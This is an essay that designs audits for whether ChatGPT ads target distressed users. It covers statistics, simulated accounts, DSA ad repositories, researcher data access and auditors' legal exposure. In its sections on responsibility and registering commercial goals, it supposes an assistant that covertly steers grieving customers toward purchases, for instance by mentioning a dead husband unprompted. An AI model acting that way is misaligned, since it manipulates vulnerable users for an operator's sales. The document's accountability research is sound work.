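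Some ads will appear before the user has mentioned any mood. MediaPost's *Marketers starting to identify first ChatGPT ads* describes Expedia ads that appeared on the first reply to a question about booking a weekend away, sooner than people had expected. These early ads can't be a response to distress, so they should be equally common in all the groups that want to buy. If they aren't, something is wrong with the accounts.

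The natural way to measure timing is a hazard rate, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Here it is the chance that the first ad appears at a given turn, among conversations that have had no ad so far:

hazard at turn t = conversations whose first ad appears at turn t ÷ conversations with no ad before turn t

If 40 of 1,000 conversations show an ad on the first reply, the hazard at that turn is 4%, and 960 conversations have not yet shown one. If 48 of those show their first ad on the second reply, the hazard is 48 ÷ 960, or 5%. An auditor who instead averaged the number of turns before the first ad would have to leave out every conversation that ended without an ad, which is most of them.

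An auditor can also use hazards to detect short bursts that a simple count would dilute. Suppose the hazard is normally 5% at every turn and doubles to 10% for the two replies after a user mentions distress. The chance of an ad in those two replies nearly doubles, from about 10% to 19%, but the chance of an ad anywhere in the eight replies rises only from 34% to 40%.

The main measure should therefore be the share of conversations that show an ad within two replies of the mood sentence, among those that had shown no ads before it. Later turns are harder to interpret. Conversations that easily attract ads drop out of the count sooner in the group that sees more ads, so the conversations left in the two groups become less alike. The assistant's sympathetic answers will also start to make the distressed conversations diverge from the others.

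### Recording the ads

The auditor should record the screen continuously and note the time and turn of each ad, because screenshots of finished replies would miss some ads. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a format that appears while the user waits for ChatGPT to process a prompt.

The auditor should also record when the assistant first names a brand in its own answer. This needs to be measured separately, because an assistant asked for a hotel will name hotels whether or not anyone has paid. If the assistant names brands more often after a user shows distress, the auditor would need to run the tests for answer steering that Jiang and colleagues used.

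To compare products, someone who can't see the conversations sorts the ads into categories such as hotels, loans and sleep aids. This comparison will be much less sensitive than the main one because it uses only the conversations that showed an ad. With 345 ads in each group, the auditor could reliably detect a rise in loan ads from 10% of ads to about 17%, but not a rise to 12%.

An auditor can compare wording most easily by pairing two ads from the same advertiser, one seen by a distressed user and one by a calm user. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark built on human ratings of ads in chatbot answers, offers some tested questions. For example, its raters chose which of two versions of an answer had the ad that felt more trustworthy and less manipulative. The auditor would need to add a question about whether the ad seems to refer to the user's troubles, since a warm, tactful ad could do that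 without feeling pushy.

### Telling a failed filter from targeting

If OpenAI's sensitive-context exclusion works, distressed users should see fewer ads than calm ones. Finding no difference would therefore suggest that the filter is failing, even though it would also be evidence against targeting. Suppose that calm users who want to buy, happy users, and users who calmly disclose something personal all see ads in 10% of their conversations.

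| Share of distressed conversations with an ad | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Almost none | The exclusion works |
| About 10% | The exclusion didn't apply, and there is no sign of targeting |
| About 13% | The exclusion didn't apply, and the system favours distressed users |
| About 6% | Unclear |

Two different systems could produce the 6% result. In one, the filter blocks ads in 40% of distressed conversations, and ads appear in the rest at the normal rate of 10%. In the other, the filter blocks ads in 60% of distressed conversations, but ads appear in 15% of the rest. The second system exploits the people its filter misses, yet its overall ad rate looks protective. Outsiders can't tell the two apart from this number because OpenAI doesn't publish how much its filter catches.

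Raising the simulated user's distress in steps would help, because targeting should make ads more common as distress rises, until the filter stops them. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companion chatbots, offers a ready-made scale for simulated users: no significant distress, mild, moderate or severe.

An auditor should test the filter separately, because "I've felt desperately low all week" might count as a passing reference under OpenAI's rules. An ad after that sentence wouldn't prove that the company had broken its policy. For a clear test, the auditor should count the ads in conversations that the policy plainly covers, such as several messages about an eviction.

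For *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021), Matias, Hounsel and Feamster had volunteers submit 477 ads to Facebook and Google around the 2018 US election to see how the companies applied their political advertising policies. The researchers found systematic errors in enforcement. This test would also compare a written rule with what the company does, but it would examine where accepted ads appear rather than which ads the company accepts.

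An auditor who finds no ads in conversations about eviction can't conclude that the filter always works. If only 10% of ordinary conversations attract an ad, then about 100 of 1,000 eviction conversations would have carried one without the filter. By a standard rule of thumb, an event that never happens in n chances could still have a true rate as high as 3 ÷ n. The filter could therefore be missing up to 3% of the conversations that would otherwise have carried an ad, and the auditor might still see none.

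### When the topic is the cause

People who express distress usually mention what is causing it. A man who says he can't pay the rent may see a loan ad because he is frightened or because he is talking about money. The mood sentences in this design avoid this ambiguity by giving no reason for the feeling, though this makes them sound a little bare.

Even these sentences contain words that an ad system could match to products, such as "low" to a vitamin supplement. An extra group could use the same words about someone else, for example "The woman in my novel has felt desperately low all week." If ads change just as much for the novelist, the system is responding to vocabulary rather than the user's state.

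SE Ranking tested whether ChatGPT's ads were on topic by checking if each was closer in meaning to its own prompt than to a random one. Southern reports that the share of ads that failed this test ranged from 2.6% for prompts about pets to 54.2% for news and politics. An auditor could also compare each ad with the script after deleting the mood sentence. Word matching is a good explanation for the extra ads that distressed users see if those ads are for sleep aids, but a poor one if they are mostly for hotels and fit the trip as well as other users' ads do.

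Relevance scores can depend on things other than subject matter, so a company couldn't settle the question by replying that its system judged an ad more relevant to distressed users. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), who work at Microsoft, tested GPT-4o and a smaller model trained to judge ad relevance. Changing the advertiser or the language of the text could change whether the models rated an ad as matching a search. The researchers didn't test emotional wording, but if it has a similar effect, distress could change the relevance score, and so which ads people see, by accident. Ad delivery would still depend on the user's emotional state, though the company could fix this even if it had neither intended nor profited from it.

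### Ads that arrive in a later chat

A test that ends with the conversation would miss an ad shown to the widow in a later, neutral chat, where OpenAI's exclusion might not apply.

To look for this, the auditor would:

1. Open two groups of new accounts and have each account hold one conversation, which is distressed in one group and calm in the other. Nobody asks to buy anything.
2. Have every account hold the same neutral conversation about a weekend away two, four and eight days later.
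3. Compare the ads in the later conversations only.

Since the later messages are identical, a difference between the groups larger than chance would explain would mean that something carried over from the first conversation. Comparing the groups on each of the three dates would show how long it lasted.

It is uncertain whether ChatGPT's ads work this way. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the ads depend on the current topic, not on past chats or memories. But that may not hold when personalisation is on and the ad system can use "select signals" from elsewhere in ChatGPT, so the auditor should test with it both on and off.

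Distress could carry over even if the ad system reads only the current chat. ChatGPT can remember things about its users, so it might open the later conversation by suggesting somewhere quiet after such a hard week. That would bring the user's distress into the current chat without her mentioning it again. The auditor should therefore save the assistant's replies as well as the ads, and check whether the difference comes from conversations where the assistant brought up the past.

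An account with no memory would make a good comparison, but an auditor has no perfect way to get one. OpenAI shows no ads in Temporary Chats. Logged-out users have seen ads since April, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*. They have no saved chats for the system to use, but they may differ from account holders in other ways, including which advertisers want to reach them.

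*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that, according to Microsoft, the whole conversation in a Copilot session can trigger an ad. Earlier messages can therefore affect later ads by design, so an auditor of Copilot should look for effects well beyond the next two replies.

### How many conversations are enough

The number depends on how common ads are, how big a change the auditor wants to detect, and how much risk of error is acceptable. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists (the significance level). They usually want at least an 80% chance of finding a real difference of the chosen size (the power). For two groups with ad rates p₁ and p₂, the number of conversations needed in each is about:

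n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Robinson found ads in about one in eight ChatGPT responses, so 10% is a reasonable starting rate. To detect a rise from 10% to 13%, the auditor needs 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1131) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,770 conversations per group. The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power.

That figure assumes that every conversation is independent, as if each came from a different account. In practice, an account may see many ads or few for reasons that have nothing to do with mood, such as its location or age. Statisticians describe this with the intra-account correlation, ρ, which is 0 if conversations from one account are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all turn out the same. With m conversations per account, the auditor must multiply the total by:

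1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 conversations per account and a ρ of 0.05, this comes to 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The auditor now needs about 3,450 conversations per group, from 173 accounts. The 0.05 is an assumption, and the auditor should replace it with an estimate from a small pilot. If ρ were 0.2, the auditor would need about 8,500 conversations per group.

Rarer ads raise the number steeply. This table keeps the relative increase the same, at 30%:

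| Ad rate, calm | Ad rate, distressed | Independent conversations per group | With 20 per account and ρ = 0.05 | Accounts per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32.5% | 570 | 1,110 | 56 |
| 10% | 13% | 1,770 | 3,450 | 173 |
| 3% | 3.9% | 6,450 | 12,580 | 629 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 19,820 | 38,660 | 1,933 |

The rate in the ChatGPT audit by Lurie and colleagues was just under 3%, and at that rate most university groups would be unable to run the test.

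Running more conversations from the same accounts soon adds little information. With a ρ of 0.05, 20 conversations from one account provide about as much information as 10 independent ones, and 1,000 provide less than 20 independent ones would. The test is therefore limited by the number of accounts, each of which may need its own phone number and internet connection. Six groups of 173 would take 1,038 accounts, about as many as the 1,120 that Morosini and colleagues ran on X.

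It is safer to keep each account in one group, either distressed or calm. Holding both kinds of conversation in each account would require far fewer accounts, because an account's quirks would affect both and largely cancel out. But if the ad system stores signs of distress, it would no longer treat that account's later calm conversations as calm. The difference between distressed and calm conversations would shrink, and the auditor might wrongly clear the company. The first conversation in each account is also worth analyzing separately, because no earlier distress can have influenced it.

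If the chance of a first ad is about 5% per turn, roughly one conversation in six will show an ad before the mood sentence and drop out of the main measure, so the auditor should run about 20% more conversations. The auditor will need many more to test whether distress affects ad timing more for people who want to buy than for people who don't. That test compares two differences, each with its own random error, so detecting an effect of the same size takes about four times as many conversations in total.

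### An ad market that keeps changing

Testing calm users one week and distressed users the next would give nearly worthless results, because the share of responses with ads can change in that time. Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026) first described three days of data in July. When the agency later looked at about two weeks of data, the share had risen significantly. A single large advertiser, such as BestMoney in SE Ranking's data, can also have a visible effect.

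The solution is to test in blocks. Each block contains one account from every group, all of the same age and in the same city, running the same script within the same hour. If BestMoney exhausts its budget at noon, that affects every account in the block. The auditor randomly assigns accounts to groups within each block and compares them only with others in the same block.

Blocks also make it easy to run a permutation test like AdFisher's. A computer shuffles the labels "distressed" and "calm" among the accounts in each block perhaps 10,000 times and compares the resulting differences with the observed difference. It has to shuffle whole accounts, because shuffling individual conversations would treat 20 chats from one unusual account as 20 independent pieces of evidence and make chance results look significant.

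An auditor should include a second calm group with the same script as the first. Any difference between the two calm groups is noise. If they regularly differ by three percentage points, a three-point gap between distressed and calm users is weak evidence that ads are timed to distress.

To check for opposite effects in different kinds of user, such as the effects Morosini and colleagues found on X, an auditor would need a sample as large as the original one for each kind of user.

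### Do simulated users write like distressed people?

People in distress rarely state it clearly, so an audit that uses clear statements could miss an effect that real users' wording would trigger. A script that exaggerates distress could cause the opposite error, because it might trigger a filter that most real users would not.

*VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, simulates users with 100 personas that clinicians checked for accuracy. Within each level of suicide risk, the test's designers assigned other characteristics, such as age and financial stress, at random and independently of one another. This method is worth copying because it keeps distress from always coming with poverty. That overlap made Wu and colleagues' tests of richer and poorer customers hard to interpret.

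Clinical questionnaires are a weaker form of validation. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), two personas with depression scored 24 and 46 out of 63 on a standard depression scale, where the study set its threshold at 20. Two with anxiety scored 20 out of 21 on an anxiety scale. These scores mainly show that a language model can answer questionnaires as depressed and anxious people do, not that it can write to an assistant as they would, although the study treats the scores as confirmation that the personas are valid. The near-maximum anxiety scores also suggest that the model may be exaggerating symptoms.

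Adding detail to a persona doesn't necessarily make it more realistic. *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a model to predict how many people in five groups would click on real Google ads for a jelly product. Personas with only basic facts, such as age, gender and income, gave more accurate predictions than richer ones with a personality and an occupation. Small changes in the wording of the instructions also affected accuracy. The study covered clicks in a single campaign, not how people write, so it is only a reason to be suspicious of elaborate backstories.

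Starting from real conversations seems more promising. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took real sessions between programmers and coding assistants, cut them off partway, and had a model continue them in the same style. An AI judge then compared each continuation with another real session and chose the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time. The sessions that had been continued were chosen 43% of the time, and conversations that a model had invented from scratch only 29%.

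An auditor could do something similar with donated chats, keeping the user's opening messages and adding only the mood sentence. This wouldn't work quite as well on ChatGPT, because the auditor can't restore the assistant's original replies. By the third or fourth message, the donated words might no longer fit the conversation. The auditor could still use donated data to guide message length, typing errors and time of day. *From Scroll to Sale* took the same approach on TikTok, basing the behaviour of 24 automated accounts on data from real users.

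The auditor still needs to look at the ads shown to real people. Even if the simulated users' scripts trigger no effect, a grieving person's own words might.

### A plan fixed in advance, and effects planted on purpose

With four outcomes and five comparisons for each, the auditor would run 20 tests. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 64%. An auditor who looked only for the most striking result could easily mistake chance for targeting.

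Preregistration guards against this. Before collecting data, the auditor files a dated plan that names the main comparison, the number of accounts, the rule for stopping and the reasons for discarding a conversation. Salvi and colleagues did this for both of their e-book experiments. An ad audit also needs a rule for what to do if the company changes its ad policy partway through, which is likely given how often OpenAI has changed its own. The plan should stay private until the audit ends, because a company that read the scripts in it could recognise the auditor's accounts.

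The auditor should also check that the test can find targeting when it exists. One way is to build a small chatbot with its own ads, as Tang and colleagues did for their study of hidden advertising. One version, the positive control, is programmed to show 30% more ads after a distressed message, while another responds only to the topic. The people analysing the data shouldn't know which version they have. If the sample size is right, they should detect the planted effect in about 80% of attempts, and they should mistakenly report targeting in the topic-only version no more than about 5% of the time.

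A method that works on a home-made chatbot may still fail on ChatGPT, which might identify the accounts as automated and show them no ads. The factorial design can reveal such a failure, because accounts trying to book a room should see more ads than accounts asking about cliffs. If they don't, the accounts or the recording has probably failed, and finding no difference between distressed and calm users would be uninformative.

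### Review by people who have been through it

People who have been bereaved or in debt can correct the scripts before the audit starts, for example by pointing out that nobody behind on the rent would describe it that way. Afterwards, they can judge ads whose effect depends on the reader's experience, such as an offer of "a quiet weekend for one", which a widow may find cruel even if a statistician sees no harm in it.

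Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, tried this kind of review with 16 queer participants at an AI conference. Four of them spent half an hour on a free chatbot that chose ads based on what users disclosed about their identity, relationships, mental health and money. They warned about casino promotions for people who had disclosed a gambling problem and predatory loans for people who had mentioned debt. They also worried that ads could lead queer users towards hostile communities and away from supportive ones. An auditor who sorted ads only into hotels, loans and sleep aids would have no category for ads that do this.

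The exercise was small and used a written scenario instead of a working chatbot, so its results aren't evidence of what real systems do. All the participants worked in AI or related fields. Pranav and colleagues had no ordinary audit to compare it with, and they acknowledge that they can't show that community members notice harms that technical auditors miss. Still, the step takes little effort, and the argument for it doesn't depend on much evidence, because people who haven't been in debt are guessing about what it is like.

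Reviewers should give their verdicts before they see the software's. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people test shopping assistants with and without help from AI agents. With help, the share of their attempts that exposed a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But they often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. In an ad audit, a reviewer who first sees a model's label of "not manipulative" may simply approve it.

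## What evidence would establish responsibility, and who can obtain it?

Most of the evidence would come from the company's own records. An outside audit can show that distressed users see different ads, but not why the system treats them differently, who knew about it, whether anyone intended it, or whether it harmed anybody. Regulators can order a company to hand over records that show these things. From January 2027, approved researchers in the EU will also be able to request some of these records from OpenAI.

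### What a positive result leaves open

Suppose an auditor runs a careful test with simulated accounts. Hotel ads appear in 13% of distressed conversations and 10% of calm ones, and the auditor has ruled out chance and vocabulary as explanations. This would be a strong result, but it would leave four gaps:

- **Cause.** The ranking model may have learned that distress predicts clicks, or a hotel chain may have written a context hint about lonely people. Other advertisers may also avoid unhappy conversations, which would leave the hotel with less competition.
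- **Knowledge.** People at the company may never have noticed the pattern.
- **Intent.** Staff who discover the pattern and leave it alone have behaved badly, but they didn't necessarily set out to create it.
- **Injury.** A simulated widow has no money and books no room.

How much each gap matters depends on the law. Utah's rule for mental-health chatbots requires proof only that the supplier used what someone typed to choose or shape an ad, so a regulator would mainly need to prove the cause. A US deception case based on a broken promise might require even less. If ads regularly appear beside conversations about eviction, they contradict OpenAI's help page regardless of why they appear, and an audit could supply most of the evidence.

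An ad count would help less in the other cases. Those under US unfairness law and the EU's AI Act depend on actual or likely injury, while those under the EU's rule on exploiting a misfortune depend on whether the company knew of the misfortune and applied pressure. None of these laws strictly requires proof that a company intended to exploit distress, though such proof would help any of the cases and could increase a fine.

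### Which records would fill the gaps

| Evidence | What it could establish | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Placement-classifier scores and cut-offs | Whether the filter missed the distress or something overrode it | Company; regulator by order; vetted researcher on request |
| Inputs to the ad-ranking model | Whether distress could affect which ad won | Company; regulator by order; vetted researcher on request |
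| A/B test results and messages about them | What staff knew and what they did next | Company; regulator by order; vetted researcher for some results |
| Context hints and customer lists | Whether an advertiser aimed at distressed people | Advertiser; company; regulator by order |
| An assistant's standing instructions | What the operator told it to sell, and how | Operator; usually the model's provider; regulator by order |
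| A holdout experiment | Whether emotional signals changed ads and purchases | Only the company can run it |
| Receipts, refunds and loan records | Whether a real person lost money | User; seller; regulator by order |

People who sue a company can also demand documents through the courts, if their case gets that far.

A placement score helps investigators distinguish between kinds of failure. If the filter withholds ads above a score of 0.7 and the widow's conversation scored 0.68, the filter narrowly missed it. If the conversation scored 0.9 and the ad ran anyway, investigators would need to find out what overrode the filter. Records of changes to the cut-off also matter, especially if managers raised it after seeing a revenue forecast.

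OpenAI says it runs quality evaluations and reviews incidents, so it should have incident reports and probably an estimate of how often the filter fails. If an executive had received a report that the filter missed one grieving user in ten, that report would be strong evidence that the executive knew about the failures.

The ranking model's inputs could come close to establishing the cause. If they include the filter's distress score, distress can affect the ranking directly. The score's absence wouldn't clear the company, because the model may still detect the user's mood from the text of the conversation.

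A holdout experiment would be more conclusive. The company would:

1. Leave the sensitive-context exclusion running for everyone, so that the experiment exposes nobody to ads the filter would have blocked.
2. Randomly choose a tenth of the conversations that remain eligible for ads.
3. Remove the emotional sentences and any distress score from what the ad system receives in that tenth.
4. Compare the ads, purchases and later refunds with those in the other conversations.

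Suppose, with invented figures, that 1.0% of distressed users book a room when the ad system can read their emotional sentences, and 0.8% do when it can't. Access to those sentences would then cause 2,000 extra bookings per million distressed users. Removing the equivalent sentences from calm conversations should make little difference. If it makes a large difference, the deletions probably removed something other than mood, such as useful details about the trip.

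Not all of the 2,000 bookings would have harmed the guest, since some guests may have enjoyed their stay. To find out which bookings did harm, the company would have to follow up on cancellations, complaints or, for loans, missed repayments. A regulator could ask for such an experiment in a settlement.

### What ChatGPT's ad repository will record

By January 2027, OpenAI must publish a searchable repository of the ads that ChatGPT shows in the EU. Under Article 39 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 39 DSA*, each ad must stay there until a year after its last appearance. An entry has to include:

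- the ad's content and the product or brand it promotes;
- the advertiser, and whoever paid for the ad;
- the dates when it ran;
- whether it was meant for particular groups, with the main parameters used to include or exclude people;
- how many people it reached, with figures for each member state where the ad targeted particular groups.

Suppose a hotel ad reaches 40,000 people in Germany, 600 of whom had just written about a death. The entry would report the 40,000 but not the 600, because the law requires totals and not the circumstances of each display. Article 39 also forbids including personal data about the people who saw the ad, so OpenAI couldn't publish their conversations.

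If the targeting parameters included advertisers' context hints, an auditor could search them for terms like "lonely" or "overdue rent". OpenAI doesn't regard hints as targeting rules, so it might argue that they don't belong in the repository. The DSA's preamble weakens that argument, because it calls for information on delivery criteria as well as targeting criteria. But if the system learned to favour distressed users without any such hints, an entry that listed "conversation context" would be accurate but almost useless to an auditor.

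Some of the worst ads may be the hardest to study. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that if a company removes an ad because it is illegal or breaks the company's terms, the repository must withhold the ad's content, advertiser and payer. If OpenAI took down an ad for exploiting users' distress, the repository would record the removal but not the ad's wording.

Even so, the repository should help auditors interpret their results. If a simulated user sees no loan ads, the auditor can at least check whether any lender was advertising that week.

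### How well existing repositories work

Other companies' repositories have serious gaps. In *A Year Under the DSA*, Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026) collected ads, along with the platforms' explanations for showing them, from people in Germany who had installed a browser extension. They then looked for the same ads in the repositories of Meta, Google and X.

Researchers could match only 181 of 351 Facebook ads with usable identifiers to entries in Meta's repository, compared with 399 of 438 on Instagram. They searched within a year of the ads' appearance, so the ads shouldn't have expired. For the matched ads, Meta's repository listed age, gender and location but left out interests and customer lists. X's repository left out customer lists for 93% of the ads whose explanations mentioned them.

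Benzaamia and colleagues also bought a YouTube ad, targeted it only by location (France), and left Google's automatic optimisation on. Google's repository listed demographic information and "contextual signals" among the advertiser's selections. Either Google's software had added these, or the entry was wrong. If OpenAI made a similar error, an advertiser such as a hotel could appear responsible for targeting that OpenAI's own system had introduced.

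Another of their experiments is even closer to a chat. They made the same searches from four new YouTube profiles and found 11 ads that all four received. For the profile with personalisation and search history turned on, the ad explanations listed search terms as a factor. For the other three, they listed only the time of day and general location, although the searches were the same. An explanation can therefore leave out what the user wrote even when it probably affected which ad appeared. OpenAI may not have to explain individual ads at all, since that duty applies to platforms and not to search engines.

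*Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026), by the Austrian research institute ÖIAT, reached a similar overall verdict, finding that none of Meta, TikTok, Google and Snapchat fully complied with Article 39. But ÖIAT was satisfied with Meta's targeting information, while Benzaamia and colleagues considered it incomplete, so even specialists disagree about how much the law requires.

The European Commission has begun to enforce the rule. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over its repository, and accepted binding promises from TikTok to improve. ÖIAT found that TikTok had implemented none of them by April 2026, though some deadlines had not yet passed. OpenAI might do better, particularly because it is starting from scratch, but an auditor can't assume that it will.

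### Requesting data under Article 40

Article 40(4) of the DSA also lets vetted researchers request non-public data to study systemic risks or to assess whether a company's safeguards against those risks work. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to protect the data. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group, is already using this route to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm news publishers.

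The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, includes ad-targeting data and A/B test results among its examples of data that researchers may request. Companies publish catalogues of the data they hold, but according to the recitals reproduced by Europalov, the catalogues needn't be exhaustive and don't limit what researchers can request. A researcher could therefore request placement scores even if OpenAI's catalogue didn't mention them.

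Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would make the final decision on researchers' requests for data, because OpenAI's EU company is in Dublin. Researchers can apply directly or through their own country's regulator (Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains both routes). Those who want personal data must show that they comply with data-protection law. Applicants would also need to present the problem as a systemic risk, not as a single badly timed ad.

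Article 40(12) gives a wider group of researchers, including those at non-profits, access to data publicly available on a service. This is useful on a social network, where posts are public, but adds little for private chats.

Regulators can demand more data, but they may use what they obtain under Article 40(1) only to check compliance with the DSA, as the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* shows. An authority pursuing a lender for aggressive selling would have to demand the same records under consumer law. The DSA's yearly audits may not provide the missing evidence either. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), auditors check which targeting options advertisers can select, but struggle to verify that a system doesn't infer sensitive traits.

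### Conversations donated by users

Users can provide evidence without a company's permission. Benzaamia and colleagues collected 48,511 ads and explanations from volunteers, and the data contained no identifying information. An ad in ChatGPT is much harder to interpret without the conversation, so volunteers would have to share their messages, including what they wrote about a death or a debt. Those messages may also describe a sister's illness or a husband's drinking, which the sister or husband hasn't agreed to share.

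A browser extension could reduce the loss of privacy by analysing conversations on the volunteer's own computer. It might send the auditor only a distress level, the subject, the ad and the number of turns between the disclosure and the ad. The auditor then couldn't check whether the software had judged the distress correctly, so some volunteers would still need to share full conversations.

Donated conversations would also contain few relevant ads. If severe vulnerability is as rare in ChatGPT as Sharma and colleagues found it to be in Claude, about one conversation in 300, 1,000 volunteers who each donated 100 conversations would provide about 330 such conversations. If ads appeared in 10% of them, which assumes that OpenAI's filter has no effect, there would be 33 ads to study. Donations are better suited to finding examples that auditors can reproduce with simulated accounts.

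In the EU and the UK, users can also ask a company for a copy of their personal data. A distress score stored against someone's account would probably qualify, so the widow could ask OpenAI for hers. If the company had scored the conversation and deleted the result, it would have no score to send her.

### Registering commercial goals

When an assistant itself steers the customer, the missing evidence is usually the operator's instructions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals. Investigators could then look up whether a hotel chain had told its assistant to promote upgrades. Inferring this from the assistant's wording is unreliable when the goal is hidden.

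The proposal is only one sentence long and leaves important details open. An operator could register "increase bookings" while instructing its assistant to mention loneliness, so a register of complete, dated instructions would be much better evidence than a register of summaries. A provider such as OpenAI could compare the registered text with what its model receives, since the instructions pass through its servers. The provider couldn't make this comparison for an operator that runs an open model on its own computers.

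Operators would object to publishing their sales methods, and some of those methods are legitimately confidential. The register could instead be open only to regulators, with a public note of the assistant's general goal, so that customers would know it was trying to sell upgrades but not how.

Registration would prove what an operator asked for, but not everything the assistant did afterward. If the operator's instruction was only to increase bookings, and the model mentioned the dead husband without being told to, the register would show a harmless goal. Investigators would then need to know whether the operator had read the transcripts and let the assistant continue. Registration also wouldn't help with an ad system that learned from clicks, because nobody would have written distress into its goal.

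### The auditor's own legal risk

Auditors who use simulated accounts have to deceive the company they are testing, at least about who is typing. OpenAI's terms of use have required accurate registration details and prohibited automated extraction of the model's output, so an audit with a thousand scripted accounts would probably violate those terms. The most likely consequence is that OpenAI would close the accounts, ending the audit.

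The company could also sue for breach of contract. In 2022 a federal court found that hiQ, a data company, had broken LinkedIn's terms, partly through contractors who used fake accounts. A university audit would do far less damage than hiQ, which ran a business on LinkedIn's data, but even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend.

Researchers used to worry more about criminal liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. The Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, and they feared that breaking a website's terms of service might count as this. Christian Sandvig, who helped propose sock-puppet audits of online platforms, challenged the Act in court with several others. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court held that violating a website's terms of service isn't in itself a crime under the Act, though the ruling doesn't bind other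 courts.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act the next year in *Van Buren v. United States*, which concerned a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database. The Court held that if people are entitled to access information, using it for an improper purpose doesn't by itself break the relevant part of the law. It left open whether a contract, as well as a technical barrier, can put information off limits. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. It also ruled out charges for conduct such as creating fictional accounts on housing or hiring sites in breach of their terms. An ad audit may not be security research, but it closely resembles creating those fictional accounts. An auditor who got around a block after OpenAI had closed the audit accounts would be in a weaker legal position.

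Fraud law is a less familiar risk. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, encountered it while planning a study of online age checks in which volunteers would wear disguises and present various ID cards. They had resolved the question of unauthorised access, but the study would still give the age-check systems false information. They point out that sock puppets and audits of AI systems involve similar deception.

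Federal wire fraud involves a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, and an auditor who only looks at ads obtains neither. Clicking on the ads would be less wise because it would cost advertisers money. A six-group test of the size described earlier would produce roughly 2,000 ads, and clicking on all of them at $4 a click would cost about $8,000.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour in 2024, under which AI companies would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow agreed rules. Companies may worry that scammers would claim to be researchers, so independent reviewers could approve projects in advance. For ad audits, the reviewers would also have to withhold the list of the auditor's accounts from OpenAI until the test was over, because OpenAI could treat those accounts unusually well if it knew which they were.

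### Why companies limit access

Companies' most serious reason for refusing researchers access to conversations is privacy. People who tell ChatGPT about a bereavement don't expect a university to read it. But companies have used privacy to justify blocking research that participants had agreed to. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting ads from volunteers, and cited its privacy obligations under an FTC order. An FTC official replied that the order didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

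Researchers could answer many questions about distress without using anyone's private messages. They could write 1,000 conversations themselves and ask OpenAI to run them through its filter and ad-ranking system and return the scores. The scores would show how the system treats those conversations, but not how common similar ones are in real use.

Companies also fear that people would exploit a detailed description of their safeguards. An advertiser who knew the filter's cut-off and what raised the score could try to write hints that matched conversations scoring just below the cut-off. That is a fair reason to keep the cut-off from advertisers, but not from a regulator. It is a poor reason to withhold the filter's error rate, because an advertiser who knew that a filter misses 4% of conversations about grief still wouldn't know which ones it misses.

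The ranking system is a valuable trade secret, and the European Commission lists trade secrets and the security of the service among the interests that data access must respect. A company can't simply refuse a request under Article 40 to protect these interests. It must propose another way to provide the data or a sufficient substitute, such as access on its own secure computers. Amazon challenged the DSA's duties in court, including the duty to maintain a public ad repository. The judges held that consumer protection justified opening repositories to the public, according to EU Law Analysis (2026).

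Companies could answer some of the most useful questions while revealing very little. For example, OpenAI could state whether its ad-ranking model receives the filter's distress score without disclosing how the model or the filter works.
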